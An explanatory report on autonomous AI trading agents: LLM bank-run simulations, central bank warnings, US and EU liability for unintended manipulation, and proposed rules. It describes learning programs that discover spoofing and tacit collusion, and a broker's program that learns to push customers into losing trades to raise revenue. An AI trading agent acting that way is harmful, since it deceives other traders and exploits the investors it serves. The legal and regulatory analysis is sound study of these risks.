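This is much the same learning bias that made the informed traders trade cautiously in Dou and colleagues' simulations. After a rare default, a program can start to leave every time, so it never learns that staying earns more on average. The bias raised the informed traders' profits, but in a fund it makes the programs leave together, and their own investors lose money.

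The language models weren't affected in this way, because they reasoned about average returns instead of learning from losses. Their weakness was that they disagreed about whether to leave. In the example above, if 40 investors leave and 60 stay, the whole group receives $95 instead of $110, even though each choice is reasonable given what that investor expects.

Language models decided more consistently when each received a slightly different private estimate of the investment's strength than when all had the same information. With the differing estimates, they left the investment at about the point that theory predicts. Models with identical prompts and information did not automatically act alike, which complicates the warning about similar models. Copies of a Q-learner trained in the same market may be more dangerous, because they learn the same habits from the same unlucky experiences.

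### Fifteen depositors and one bank

Language models looked much more dangerous in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026), which simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all running on the same model. In each of 12 rounds, the depositors decided whether to withdraw. The bank paid withdrawals from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount. It would survive if enough depositors stayed. The depositors could see the bank's finances from the previous round but couldn't talk to each other.

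Seven leading models from six families, including GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, each went through this five times. The bank failed in 77% of the runs. In a second setting, eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a borrower, and 83% of the runs ended in default. The third setting was a crowdfunding project that refunded everyone's money if too few people joined. The project failed in only 23% of the runs, presumably because waiting didn't damage it for the others.

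The models differed more than the averages show. Four of the seven never saved the bank. The other three saved it in about half of their attempts and accounted for all eight successful runs.

These results are more consistent with *Ex Machina* than they seem. Fu and colleagues chose settings in which either success or failure was possible, and language models in the fund experiment disagreed in the same kind of setting. That disagreement led some investors to leave, and the game ended. In Fu and colleagues' study, the first withdrawals forced the bank to sell assets, so the remaining depositors saw weaker finances in the next round. A few cautious decisions could therefore give everyone else a good reason to leave.

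The experiment's design probably makes bank runs more common, though. Each model reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used it to draw the action at random instead of having the model choose. A depositor that reports only a 10% chance in each round has about a 28% chance of staying for all 12 rounds (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). Mild doubt can therefore empty the bank even if every depositor would have stayed when made to choose. Fu and colleagues also deliberately set up a bank that small changes could push towards either survival or failure, so the failure rates are not a forecast for real banks.

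Binding promises helped a good deal. When depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before leaving, the bank failed in 26% of runs. Offering depositors money to stay helped less than the coalition did, partly because fewer of them committed early. For the loans, an agreement that the borrower proposed to its lenders worked best. All these arrangements depend on software that enforces the promise, and customers might not want their agents to give up the right to withdraw.

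### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank of England's April finding that agentic AI didn't yet pose a systemic risk came from the March 2026 meeting of its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole UK financial system. According to the Bank's record, the committee expected the risk to grow because more firms intended to use advanced AI, and it asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

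Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in June that agents could amplify volatility if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers" (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*). She also said that investors were mostly using AI for lower-risk work such as research. Such similarity could arise among Robinhood's built-in agents, because customers choose between models from only two companies.

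Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, has worried about this for longer. In his speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) described two dangers. Programs that trade on what assets are worth could make markets "more brittle and highly correlated", and programs that study other people's orders could learn to amplify shocks (reported in Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, but he named herding as a possible risk (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

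Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in the speech *Principals and Agents*, listed in the Bank of England's *Speeches*. According to Jakubowski's (2026) summary in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The simulations described earlier support the concern about collusion, at least in some artificial markets. The concern about liquidity has a precedent in 2010, when the firms that usually stood ready to trade pulled back at the same time.

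Five days later, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a related problem. He said agents acting for ordinary bank customers could speed up bank runs even if each one followed its customer's wishes, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Something close to this happened in Fu and colleagues' simulated bank, but nobody has yet seen it in a real one.

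To study trading more directly, the Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which puts AI portfolio managers into simulated markets. The difference between Q-learners and language models in *Ex Machina* suggests that such tests need to cover several kinds of agent, and mixtures of them, before researchers can infer much about a real market from the results.

In its November assessment, the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important financial work limited. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) also reports an October survey by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Among firms that completed the full survey, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial firms' agents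 in general, so these figures don't show how many of the agents trade.

Tightly restricting each agent also wouldn't necessarily prevent a crash. The fund's program in 2010 could only sell one kind of contract, at a fixed share of the market's volume.

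## Who is liable when no person intended the manipulation?

A firm can be liable for manipulation that nobody there intended, but this depends heavily on where it trades. Most of the relevant US rules require proof that somebody meant to deceive or was at least reckless. The EU's main ban focuses more on the effect of the orders, so the same firm would find it harder to avoid a fine there. Neither system deals well with programs that learn to compete less with each other without any contact between their owners.

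Suppose a small firm deploys a Q-learning program to trade shares and futures, with maximising profit as its only goal. The program works as a market maker, so it can place and cancel orders freely. In training it learned to spoof, much as Byrd's program did, but the engineers checked only its profits. After three months of live trading, an exchange notices that the program cancels almost all of its largest orders within a second, usually just after filling a small order on the other side of the book. The firm has made $1 million, and nobody there asked the program to spoof or knew that it was doing so.

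### What US authorities would have to prove

For shares, regulators would probably rely on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which are general bans on fraud and manipulation. The US has no separate spoofing statute for securities, as Patomak's *Spoofing Enforcement Cases and Steps to Protect Your Firm* notes. These provisions require scienter, an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Most courts also accept recklessness, which is much worse than carelessness. A reckless person ignores a danger so obvious that they must have known about it.

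Congress banned spoofing by name in futures markets in 2010, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, excludes reckless trading from this definition in its *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013).

The same paragraph of the statute contains two other bans with lower standards of intent. One appears to require no guilty state of mind (Kluchenek, *Deterring Disruption*, 2013). The other covers reckless as well as intentional conduct (Cadwalader, *CME and ICE Disruptive Trading Practices Rules Summary Chart*, 2015).

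| US rule | What it bans | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Violating bids or offers (futures) | Buying above the best ask or selling below the best bid | None |
| Disorderly closing (futures) | Disregard for orderly trading in the closing period | Intent or recklessness |
| Spoofing (futures) | Placing orders one means to cancel | Intent to cancel |
| Rule 180.1 (futures) | Manipulative or fraudulent schemes | Intent or recklessness |
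| Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 (securities) | Manipulative or fraudulent schemes | Intent, or in most courts recklessness |

Congress included intent in its ban on spoofing, although it could have left it out. The firm in the example therefore has a strong defence to a spoofing charge, because a program isn't a legal person and nobody at the firm meant to cancel any orders. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), written by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, says the CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for their algorithms. But it is unclear how those precedents apply to a program that places and withdraws orders by its own logic.

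Rule 180.1 gives the CFTC a better chance, since recklessness is enough. The engineers' failure to look at the orders might only be careless, but ignoring an alert or switching off a monitoring system would look more like recklessness. Published experiments also make the danger harder to overlook each year. Lawyers already cite studies in which programs discovered manipulation on their own, according to Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026).

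A firm can defend itself by saying it didn't know what its program was doing, but only until the exchange contacts it about the trading. Anyone who leaves the program running after that knows what the program is doing.

For shares, the SEC can also use Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that negligence is enough to violate two parts of that section. One of them bans practices that operate as a fraud on a buyer of securities. It might cover a program that spoofs to sell shares at an inflated price, but not one that spoofs to buy them cheaply, because the victim there is a seller.

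### How prosecutors proved intent against Coscia

Programs have carried out illegal manipulation before, but in the leading cases people designed them to do it. In 2011 the futures trader Michael Coscia commissioned two programs that placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the appeal ruling that upheld his conviction, describes one round in copper futures:

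1. The program offered five contracts for sale at $3.2755 a pound, slightly above the market price.
2. It placed large buy orders at $3.2740, then $3.2745, then $3.2750. Demand seemed to be rising, and the five contracts sold.
3. It bid for five contracts at $3.2750 and placed orders to sell 184 contracts, first at $3.2770 and then at $3.2765. Now supply seemed to be growing.
4. Once it had bought its five contracts, it cancelled the large orders.

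Each contract covered 25,000 pounds of copper, so this made $62.50 in about two-thirds of a second. The programs repeated the process tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks and made $1.4 million.

Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could have traded with them while they were open, and that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The design of his programs undermined this defence. Their programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted something "like a decoy". The code cancelled a large order after a set time, when part of it filled, or when the small order filled completely. Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017) reports that one judge at the appeal hearing pointed to Park's testimony as critical to showing intent.

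The design was also evidence against the point about cancellations. The court explained, in a passage quoted in Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, that honest traders cancel when something changes after they place an order, whereas a spoofer never intends the order to fill. Trading records supported the prosecution's account. On one exchange, only 0.5% of Coscia's large orders led to trades, compared with about 52% of his small ones. He received a three-year prison sentence.

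### Athena's e-mails

Athena Capital Research, a New York trading firm, manipulated closing prices with orders it did want to fill. At the end of each day, the Nasdaq exchange holds an auction that sets a share's closing price. When there were more buyers than sellers for a share, Athena would agree to sell in the auction, then buy the shares it needed in the last two seconds of ordinary trading. These purchases raised the closing price at which it sold.

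From June to December 2009, Athena's trading through a program it called Gravy made up more than 70% of Nasdaq volume in the affected shares during the seconds before the close, according to the SEC (2014).

Traders ordinarily buy shares they have agreed to deliver, so the trades alone could have had an innocent explanation. Athena's e-mails made that hard to believe. In one, staff described what they were doing as "owning the game". In another, a manager told a colleague to "always do our gravy with enough size", The Independent reported. Athena paid $1 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

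### What a court would see instead

In the example, the programmer would testify that the instruction was to maximise profit. The code would contain a general learning rule and a table of numbers, but no line that cancels a large order when a small one fills. The firm's e-mails would be about returns.

The trading records might look just like Coscia's. US courts allow circumstantial evidence of intent, as the Seventh Circuit confirmed in his case, so a jury in the example might wrongly infer from the pattern that somebody had planned the manipulation.

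If courts inferred intent from every trading pattern that looks like spoofing, they would punish some firms for plans they never made. But if courts always required a witness or an e-mail to prove intent, dishonest firms could exploit that. A manager could train a program against simulated traders who trust the order book, reward it only for profit, and wait until it spoofs, without ever putting the plan in writing. The evidence would be similar to that left by a manager who really didn't know the program would spoof.

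Joseph Hall (2026), a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, wrote in September that securities laws often assume an identifiable human who made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control. In articles published that June and July, he had still treated a program that devises its own manipulative strategy as a hypothetical. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) quotes him as saying that the law on manipulation "has always been built around an actor whose intent is to mislead".

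### The EU's test of effects

Ignorance would be a much weaker defence for the firm under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation. Under Article 12, placing an order is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it secures a price at an abnormal or artificial level. The article explicitly includes algorithmic and high-frequency strategies, and covers cancelling orders as well as placing them.

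The definition doesn't require intent. A firm can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that regulators formally accept, but spoofing is not such a practice, so the firm in the example would probably have broken the rule. National regulators must be able to fine a company at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover for manipulation.

Intent still matters in some ways. EU law requires countries to criminalise manipulation only when it is serious and intentional, so a prison sentence would be unlikely when no person intended it. It is also hard to say what makes a signal false without considering what the trader wanted. An honest market maker's offer to buy 5,000 shares suggests that somebody wants 5,000 shares, and that was true even if the market maker cancels the offer a second later because the price has moved. The EU's list of suspicious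 practices describes spoofing partly by the trader's lack of intention to execute the orders.

Azzutti's doctoral dissertation at the University of Hamburg, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (2024), finds significant gaps in the EU rules despite their focus on effects. It argues that uncertain prohibitions and fragmented enforcement weaken deterrence. It also distinguishes people's misuse of AI from misconduct by the AI itself, a difference that an order record may not reveal. Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and H. Siegfried Stiehl had raised the problem in a 2021 article on manipulation and tacit collusion by self-learning programs.

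### Collusion without an agreement

It is harder to hold anyone liable for tacit collusion than for spoofing, even in the EU. In the earlier example, two informed traders would each order 400 shares if they competed and 300 if they formed a cartel. Suppose the traders are learning programs run by two separate firms, and each program settles on 300 after watching past prices. The firms' managers have not contacted each other or noticed what the programs are doing.

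Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires an agreement, a decision by an association of firms, or a concerted practice. A concerted practice can be much looser than an agreement, but the firms must still knowingly cooperate instead of competing. Both laws allow a firm to observe its rivals and adapt to them independently. The two firms would therefore probably have broken neither law, even if their programs punish each other for large orders.

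Manipulation law is poorly suited to cases where a trader buys less than it otherwise would. A trader who orders 300 shares instead of 400 hasn't placed a false order, and traders have no general duty to buy more.

The case would be different if the firms knowingly used a common supplier to coordinate their trading. Competition lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the supplier as the hub. In a 2023 draft, Dou and colleagues compared the learning bias in their simulations to such a conspiracy, because programs with the same flaw can all earn high profits. The comparison is a legal stretch, because two firms can make the same mistake with similar software without agreeing to anything.

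The economist Joseph Harrington has discussed whether the law should instead define collusion as high prices maintained by a scheme of rewards and punishments. That definition could cover the price-trigger programs, which trade aggressively after a large price move, but not the timid programs, even though their owners could earn just as much. It might also make honest firms nervous about responding to a rival, since a trader who responds to aggressive trading by trading aggressively may just be competing.

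### Treating the program's conduct as the firm's

One proposal for handling manipulation is to treat a program's actions as its owner's. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, describe a version by law professor Daniel Gervais and Stanford fellow John Nay. They point out that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute employees' intent to companies, which have no minds.

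If an employee secretly spoofed to make money for the firm, US law could hold the firm responsible even if its managers knew nothing. Replacing that employee with a program shouldn't reduce the firm's liability.

Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: how autonomous it is, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where its owner uses it. The trading program would score highly on several. An expert could also retrain the program without the option to cancel orders, to test whether its large orders depend on cancellation. If it then stopped placing them, the orders would have served the purpose that the spoofing ban describes.

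However, this is evidence about the program's strategy, not the firm's guilt. As a program becomes more autonomous, the case for calling its conduct intentional gets stronger, but the link between that conduct and any person's decision gets weaker. If the program's intent is treated as the firm's, a firm that took every reasonable precaution could be punished as severely as Coscia was.

California has adopted a narrower rule for civil cases. Since 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. As Lee and colleagues explain, defendants can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or who caused it. A fraud claim also still requires proof of intent.

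### Careless firms and careful ones

Another answer is to punish firms for negligent design or supervision. A court would ask whether a reasonable firm would have tested the program, limited its actions or watched its orders, instead of looking for an intent to spoof. Choudhuri notes in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence* that US law already uses a negligence standard for misleading documents in new share offerings.

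American judges sometimes explain negligence with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P · L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. Suppose that monitoring would cost the firm $300,000 and prevent a 10% chance of spoofing that costs other traders $5 million. The expected harm is $500,000, so it is negligent not to monitor. If the firm considered only the $1 million it might earn from spoofing, it would get 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000 and wrongly conclude that monitoring wasn't worth the money.

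The choice of L matters because a manipulator can gain far less than the victims lose, as happened in Byrd's simulation. When sentencing Coscia, the courts accepted his gain as a substitute for his victims' losses.

Negligence is hard to apply because nobody has settled what a reasonable precaution would be. A firm could install something like Byrd's recogniser and pass an inspection, yet its trading agents could still do much of the same harm.

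Strict liability avoids this argument by making the firm pay even if it was careful. It would give firms a reason to prevent harm that inspectors don't know how to look for, and to avoid using a program when the danger outweighs the profit. Choudhuri objects that holding people responsible for conduct they couldn't have foreseen would discourage useful innovation. A small firm may also be unable to pay for losses many times its profit. And many people who were harmed would never sue: one of Coscia's victims lost $480 in less than half a second.

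The FAIRR Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2023, combined strict liability with negligence. According to Choudhuri, it would have made anyone who deploys AI strictly liable unless they had taken reasonable preventive steps. That exception makes the rule close to negligence, but the firm would have to show that it was careful.

A fine will affect what the program learns only if the firm includes it in the program's reward, much as Martínez-Miranda and colleagues built the cost of fines into their grid.

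### Judging the harm alone

Azzutti proposes a "harm-centric" definition of manipulation and several layers of liability. Under a test based purely on effects, it wouldn't matter whether the orders came from Coscia, an employee or a Q-table.

Honest trading can have the same effects as manipulation. A pension fund's large purchase can raise a price and draw in momentum traders who lose money when it falls. A market maker can cancel a large order that others relied on. If regulators punished firms for every such loss, market makers might offer fewer shares or quote wider spreads.

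A workable test would have to separate the harm caused by manipulation from the ordinary costs of trading, and simulations could help. Rauterberg (2025) explains in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* that a simulated market can include the details of real exchanges and show how other traders respond to a manipulator. A regulator could run the market with and without the suspect program and compare the results. But each side would probably bring its own simulation, and the results would depend on how easily the simulated traders were fooled.

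The law could instead define violations by the effects of the trading and base penalties on the firm's conduct. Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, suggests a similar approach to penalties. According to The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*, he wants tougher penalties for AI-related misconduct but leniency for firms that try to prevent it, based on a score like the one US courts use when sentencing companies. Critics worry that setting standards case by case leaves firms uncertain and leads to uneven punishment.

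This combination seems fairer than treating the firm in the example as either innocent or a deliberate spoofer. The firm might have to stop the program and give up the $1 million even if it had been careful, pay a fine if it had been careless, and face criminal charges only if somebody meant to manipulate the market. Regulators would still need a reliable way to identify the manipulation.

### When the owner is an app customer

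A professional firm at least chooses its program and can inspect its orders. Suppose instead that a Robinhood customer connects an agent, asks it to make as much money as possible, and lets it trade without approval. The agent starts placing and cancelling orders in a thinly traded share. The customer owns the account, Robinhood sends the orders to market, and another company developed the model.

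In its *Agentic Trading overview*, Robinhood tells customers who use an agent that "all investment decisions are yours". The company's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing its built-in agent before release, went further. Under it, the tester took full responsibility for spoofing and other manipulation by the agent "regardless of whether you intended it". Anthropic ran the model, which Robinhood said it had not developed or trained.

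Such terms can settle whether a customer or a broker bears a loss, but they don't bind a regulator or the trader on the other side. They also can't establish that a customer who had no idea what the agent was doing intended to cancel orders. That customer might still be liable under the EU's test, since the orders could be manipulative without any intent.

Approving each trade may not help the customer much, because a spoof is a sequence of orders and cancellations, and each step can look harmless by itself. The broker can see the whole sequence and compare it with other accounts. The model's developer may also receive order histories and cancellations, as the employee terms allowed, but those terms barred it from using the data for anything except providing the service. So the broker is the best placed of the three to notice the pattern, though the developer may be better able to change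 the model's behaviour.

The companies' legal status is also unclear. LexBlog asks whether an agent's developer, the platform that runs it or the firm that licenses it is legally the adviser when the agent gives investment advice. Davis Polk quotes Hall's argument that these regulatory categories assume people do the work under human supervision. Hall wants Congress to act promptly rather than leave enforcement to trial and error, as happened with cryptocurrency. Lawyers spent years arguing over whether crypto developers were liable for what others did with their software, and LexBlog says they never reached a definitive answer.

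## What rules apply to autonomous traders, and what do regulators propose?

Few rules deal specifically with autonomous traders. In the US and the EU, these programs fall under general electronic trading rules, which regulators wrote mainly to stop software faults and oversized orders. Those rules can prevent accidents like Knight Capital's. They are less effective against a program that works as intended but has learned a harmful strategy, especially if it learned the strategy after its last test.

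### Checks before an order reaches the market

Only brokers and other members can send orders to a US stock exchange, so most trading programs use a broker's connection. Some brokers used to let customers send unchecked orders under the broker's name. The SEC ended this with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that limit their own financial exposure and keep them within the law (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010).

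A broker's system must reject an order before it goes out if it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. The system must also reject orders that have obviously wrong prices or sizes or appear to be duplicates. According to Mondaq, the broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The rule was already in force when Knight's software failed in 2012, and the SEC brought its first case under it against Knight. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but nothing blocked new orders when the account passed that limit. Knight paid a $12 million penalty. The brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, has found similar weaknesses at other firms. Its *Market Access Rule* lists among them unreasonable limits and reliance on vendors' controls that the broker doesn't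 understand.

A credit limit works the same way before and after a program retrains because it doesn't depend on how the program makes decisions. For the same reason, it can't distinguish spoofing from honest trading. The false order in the earlier spoofing example, for 5,000 shares at $9.98, commits at most $49,900, so it passes if the customer's limit is $100,000.

The market access rule also requires brokers to send their surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades. But a spoofer's large orders rarely fill, so those reports would show mostly its small, ordinary-looking trades. Staff also need records of cancelled orders to spot the pattern.

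The CFTC regulates futures. In 2015 it proposed Regulation AT, which would have made some algorithmic traders register and let the agency inspect their source code. Trading firms objected that the code was among their most valuable secrets. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the plan and instead adopted broad principles that leave exchanges to write the detailed rules. Source code would have revealed little about a Q-learning program's strategy anyway, because the strategy is in the table of numbers the program has learned.

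### Testing a program that keeps learning

EU rules cover how programs work in more detail. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms that trade by algorithm to prevent erroneous orders and disorderly trading. In the text published by Better Regulation, firms must also ensure that their systems "cannot be used for any purpose" that breaks the Market Abuse Regulation. That wording fits a person who uses a program to manipulate a market better than it fits a program that learns to manipulate without anyone intending it.

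A technical standard called RTS 6 fills in the details. Firms have to test their algorithms away from the live market, monitor them in real time and have a kill switch that cancels all their open orders at once. Here is how the main controls would probably deal with a program that has learned to spoof:

| Control | What it is for | Effect on the spoofer |
|---|---|---|
| Price limits | Orders priced far from the market | None, because its false orders are close to the best price |
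| Size limits | Orders that are too large | None, unless the limit is low |
| Message limits | Too many orders and cancellations | Slows it if it spoofs very often |
| Repetition limits | A strategy that runs too many times | Pauses it until staff restart it |
| Surveillance | Signs of manipulation | Can detect it if the system recognises the pattern |
| Kill switch | Emergencies | Stops it once somebody notices |

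RTS 6 allows real-time monitoring systems up to five seconds to raise an alert. One round of Coscia's spoofing took about two-thirds of a second, so monitoring is more likely to stop repeated spoofing than a single round.

The controls are better at stopping mistakes, provided staff can't easily override them. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up warning about the rest, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order.

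The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, reviewed firms' controls after this crash. Most firms had them, but some controls were not robust. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published in February 2026, says that firms need "hard blocks" that a trader can't override alone. Firms should also check the total when an algorithm splits a large order into small ones, which could have caught Knight's runaway program.

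ESMA's briefing is the clearest official account of how EU rules apply to a program that changes after testing, though it isn't binding. Firms must retest an algorithm after every "material change", and ESMA's examples include retraining a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change.

One small recalibration can change how a Q-learner trades. Suppose its table gives an honest offer a value of 6.00 and a large false order a value of 5.99. If a single good result raises the second value to 6.01, the program will place the false order nearly every time it is in that situation, although only one entry has changed, by 0.02. A firm that judges changes by their size could easily miss this, so it also needs to check what the program does.

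The simplest solution is to switch off learning before the test and keep it off in the live market. A copy of the program can continue learning elsewhere and replace the live version once it passes its own test. The firm can't adapt as quickly this way, and quick adaptation may be the reason it wanted a learning program.

Retesting also helps only if the test can reveal the harm. Replaying fixed past prices wouldn't show that a program has learned to move the market. The stress tests in RTS 6 wouldn't show it either. In those tests, a firm checks that its systems can process twice their recent peak volume, and a program that spoofs can still pass.

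Human approval of a language-model agent's orders doesn't necessarily exempt a firm from the rules. If the agent chooses the price or quantity and a person only approves the order, ESMA's briefing still counts this as algorithmic trading. An agent that only suggests an investment, leaving the person to create the order, falls outside the definition.

A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for it and must be able to switch it off without that company's consent. Meeting this responsibility could be difficult if an AI developer updates the underlying model without telling the firm, because the firm wouldn't know it needed to retest. Its contract would have to require notice of updates.

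The EU's AI Act adds little for now. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. ESMA notes that AI trading isn't on the high-risk list, though the list is reviewed every year. An agent that deals directly with people may have to tell them that it is an AI, which could help its user but not the trader on the other side of its orders.

### What regulators proposed in 2026

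The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, has gone furthest in considering programs that learn harmful strategies by themselves. Its exploratory report *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026) describes spoofing and tacit collusion as strategies a self-learning algorithm might discover without anyone intending it. The report also says that fully autonomous trading by AI agents isn't yet widespread.

The AFM wants firms to be able to prove that their safeguards still work after deployment and after each retraining, because later training can weaken earlier safeguards. It suggests they keep records of model versions, retraining, changes to the program's objective and human interventions. Regulators should watch what the program does in the market instead of relying on the firm's built-in safeguards. Byrd's experiment supports this advice, since the fast traders still lost heavily with the safeguards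 in place.

The AFM proposes that every agent able to place, change or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company answerable for it. If an agent creates other agents, they would inherit its regulatory status. The proposal would make it easier to find the responsible party, but it wouldn't settle what that party is guilty of when nobody intended the manipulation.

The AFM also suggests reinterpreting the EU's ban on manipulation to cover false information planted for trading programs to read. As an example, it cites a false post on X in April 2025 about a pause in US tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, and the gain vanished after the White House denied the story. The episode is weaker evidence about AI than the AFM implies, because CNBC repeated the claim on air and people could have traded on it too.

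The AFM also wants tests of whether similar models would all react the same way in a crisis. A firm can't run such a test properly without its competitors' programs, so a regulator or an exchange would have to organise it. The AFM asks whether authorities need new powers to intervene when interactions between models disrupt a market. It plans to discuss these questions with the industry and other regulators, and to work out which risks require new legislation.

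In the US, the CFTC is still mostly asking questions. In March it set up a task force on AI and autonomous systems, crypto assets, and prediction markets. Its chair, Michael Selig, said in May that the agency might regulate how exchanges and other firms it oversees use AI (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*). WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that he was particularly concerned about riskier uses such as trading and financial advice, but didn't want to stifle innovation.

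The task force held a public forum on 28 October. One session covered which CFTC requirements might apply when an agent trades for somebody else, but the agenda listed no decisions, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026). Selig promised a "grounded" approach and asked for the industry's views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. His questions in October included who should have to register and whether markets need "know your agent" checks.

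Registration is already a problem for software developers. Introducing brokers, firms that bring in orders for futures and similar contracts, normally have to register with the CFTC. Developers fear that adding a convenient feature to a crypto wallet could put them in this category, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Chair Michael Selig Signals Push for Formal Regulations Clarifying Broker Registration* (2026). In March the agency's staff gave the wallet maker Phantom a no-action letter, a promise not to recommend enforcement if the company meets certain conditions.

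Unlike a wallet, a trading agent can choose the trade as well as transmit it. A developer who charges for that service may look more like a trading adviser, and trading advisers also usually have to register. Existing registration rules are also based on the assumption that people design the strategies. FINRA, for example, requires employees of its member firms to register if they are mainly responsible for designing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm. When a program changes its own strategy by learning, there may be no employee who is mainly responsible for the change.

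"Know your agent" presumably means checks like those brokers make on new customers. A broker might record who owns an agent, which model it runs on and what it is allowed to trade. These records would help investigators, but they could go out of date much faster than a customer's name and address, because a learning program can change its strategy completely while keeping the same name, owner and permissions.

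India already has a rule about such changes, at least for the products that small investors use. SEBI's 2025 framework requires algorithms to be registered with an exchange and their orders to carry an identifier. If the customer can't see an algorithm's logic, its provider has to register it again whenever that logic changes. This is simple for a program that people update twice a year, but one that revises its estimates after every trade could need thousands of registrations a day, unless SEBI counts only the learning rule as the logic. In that case, the program could learn to spoof without a new registration.

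SEBI is now writing broader guidelines on AI. In November its chair, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said the guidelines would require companies to disclose their use of AI, be accountable for it and keep critical decisions under human supervision. IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026) says they follow a consultation that began in June 2025. ETV Bharat's *Balancing Tech And Trust* (2026) reports that companies will not be allowed to rely only on machines for critical decisions.

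Much will depend on what counts as critical. Requiring human approval of every order would end fast automated trading, and a tired employee who approves hundreds of orders an hour is a weak safeguard. It would be more practical for a person to approve each new version of a bot's strategy before the bot uses it.

### When the broker's own program is the problem

Existing rules mainly protect the market from traders' programs. In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule to protect investors from programs run by their own brokers and advisers.

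Brokers often make money when customers trade, even if the customers lose money. In the order book from the first section, a customer who buys 100 shares at $10.01 and sells them at $9.99 loses $2 to the market maker. In the US, the market maker may pay the broker for sending it such orders, say 40 cents for the two trades. If the broker's app uses a learning program to choose notifications and rewards it for revenue, a message that persuades the customer to make these two pointless trades adds 0.40 to the program's reward, which doesn't count the customer's $2 loss.

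The SEC's proposal would have required firms to look for conflicts like this wherever they used "covered technology" in dealing with investors. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect; telling customers about it wouldn't have been enough. In the example, the broker could remove revenue from the reward or add the customer's losses to it.

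Industry groups objected most strongly to the breadth of the proposal. It covered almost any algorithm, model or similar method that predicts or guides investment behaviour, which critics said could include ordinary spreadsheets and retirement calculators. They argued that firms might drop useful tools rather than document every possible conflict of interest. They also said the proposal duplicated existing law, since advisers must already put clients first and brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment.

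The criticism of the definition was largely justified, because a rule aimed at programs that learn to exploit customers doesn't need to cover a spreadsheet. The second objection is less convincing, because the duty on brokers applies only when they make a recommendation. A notification that a share is "on the move" can get someone to trade without recommending anything, and a program that learns to increase the firm's revenue would tend to find such messages. A narrower rule might have covered only systems that learn from customers' behaviour and use the firm's revenue as part of their goal.

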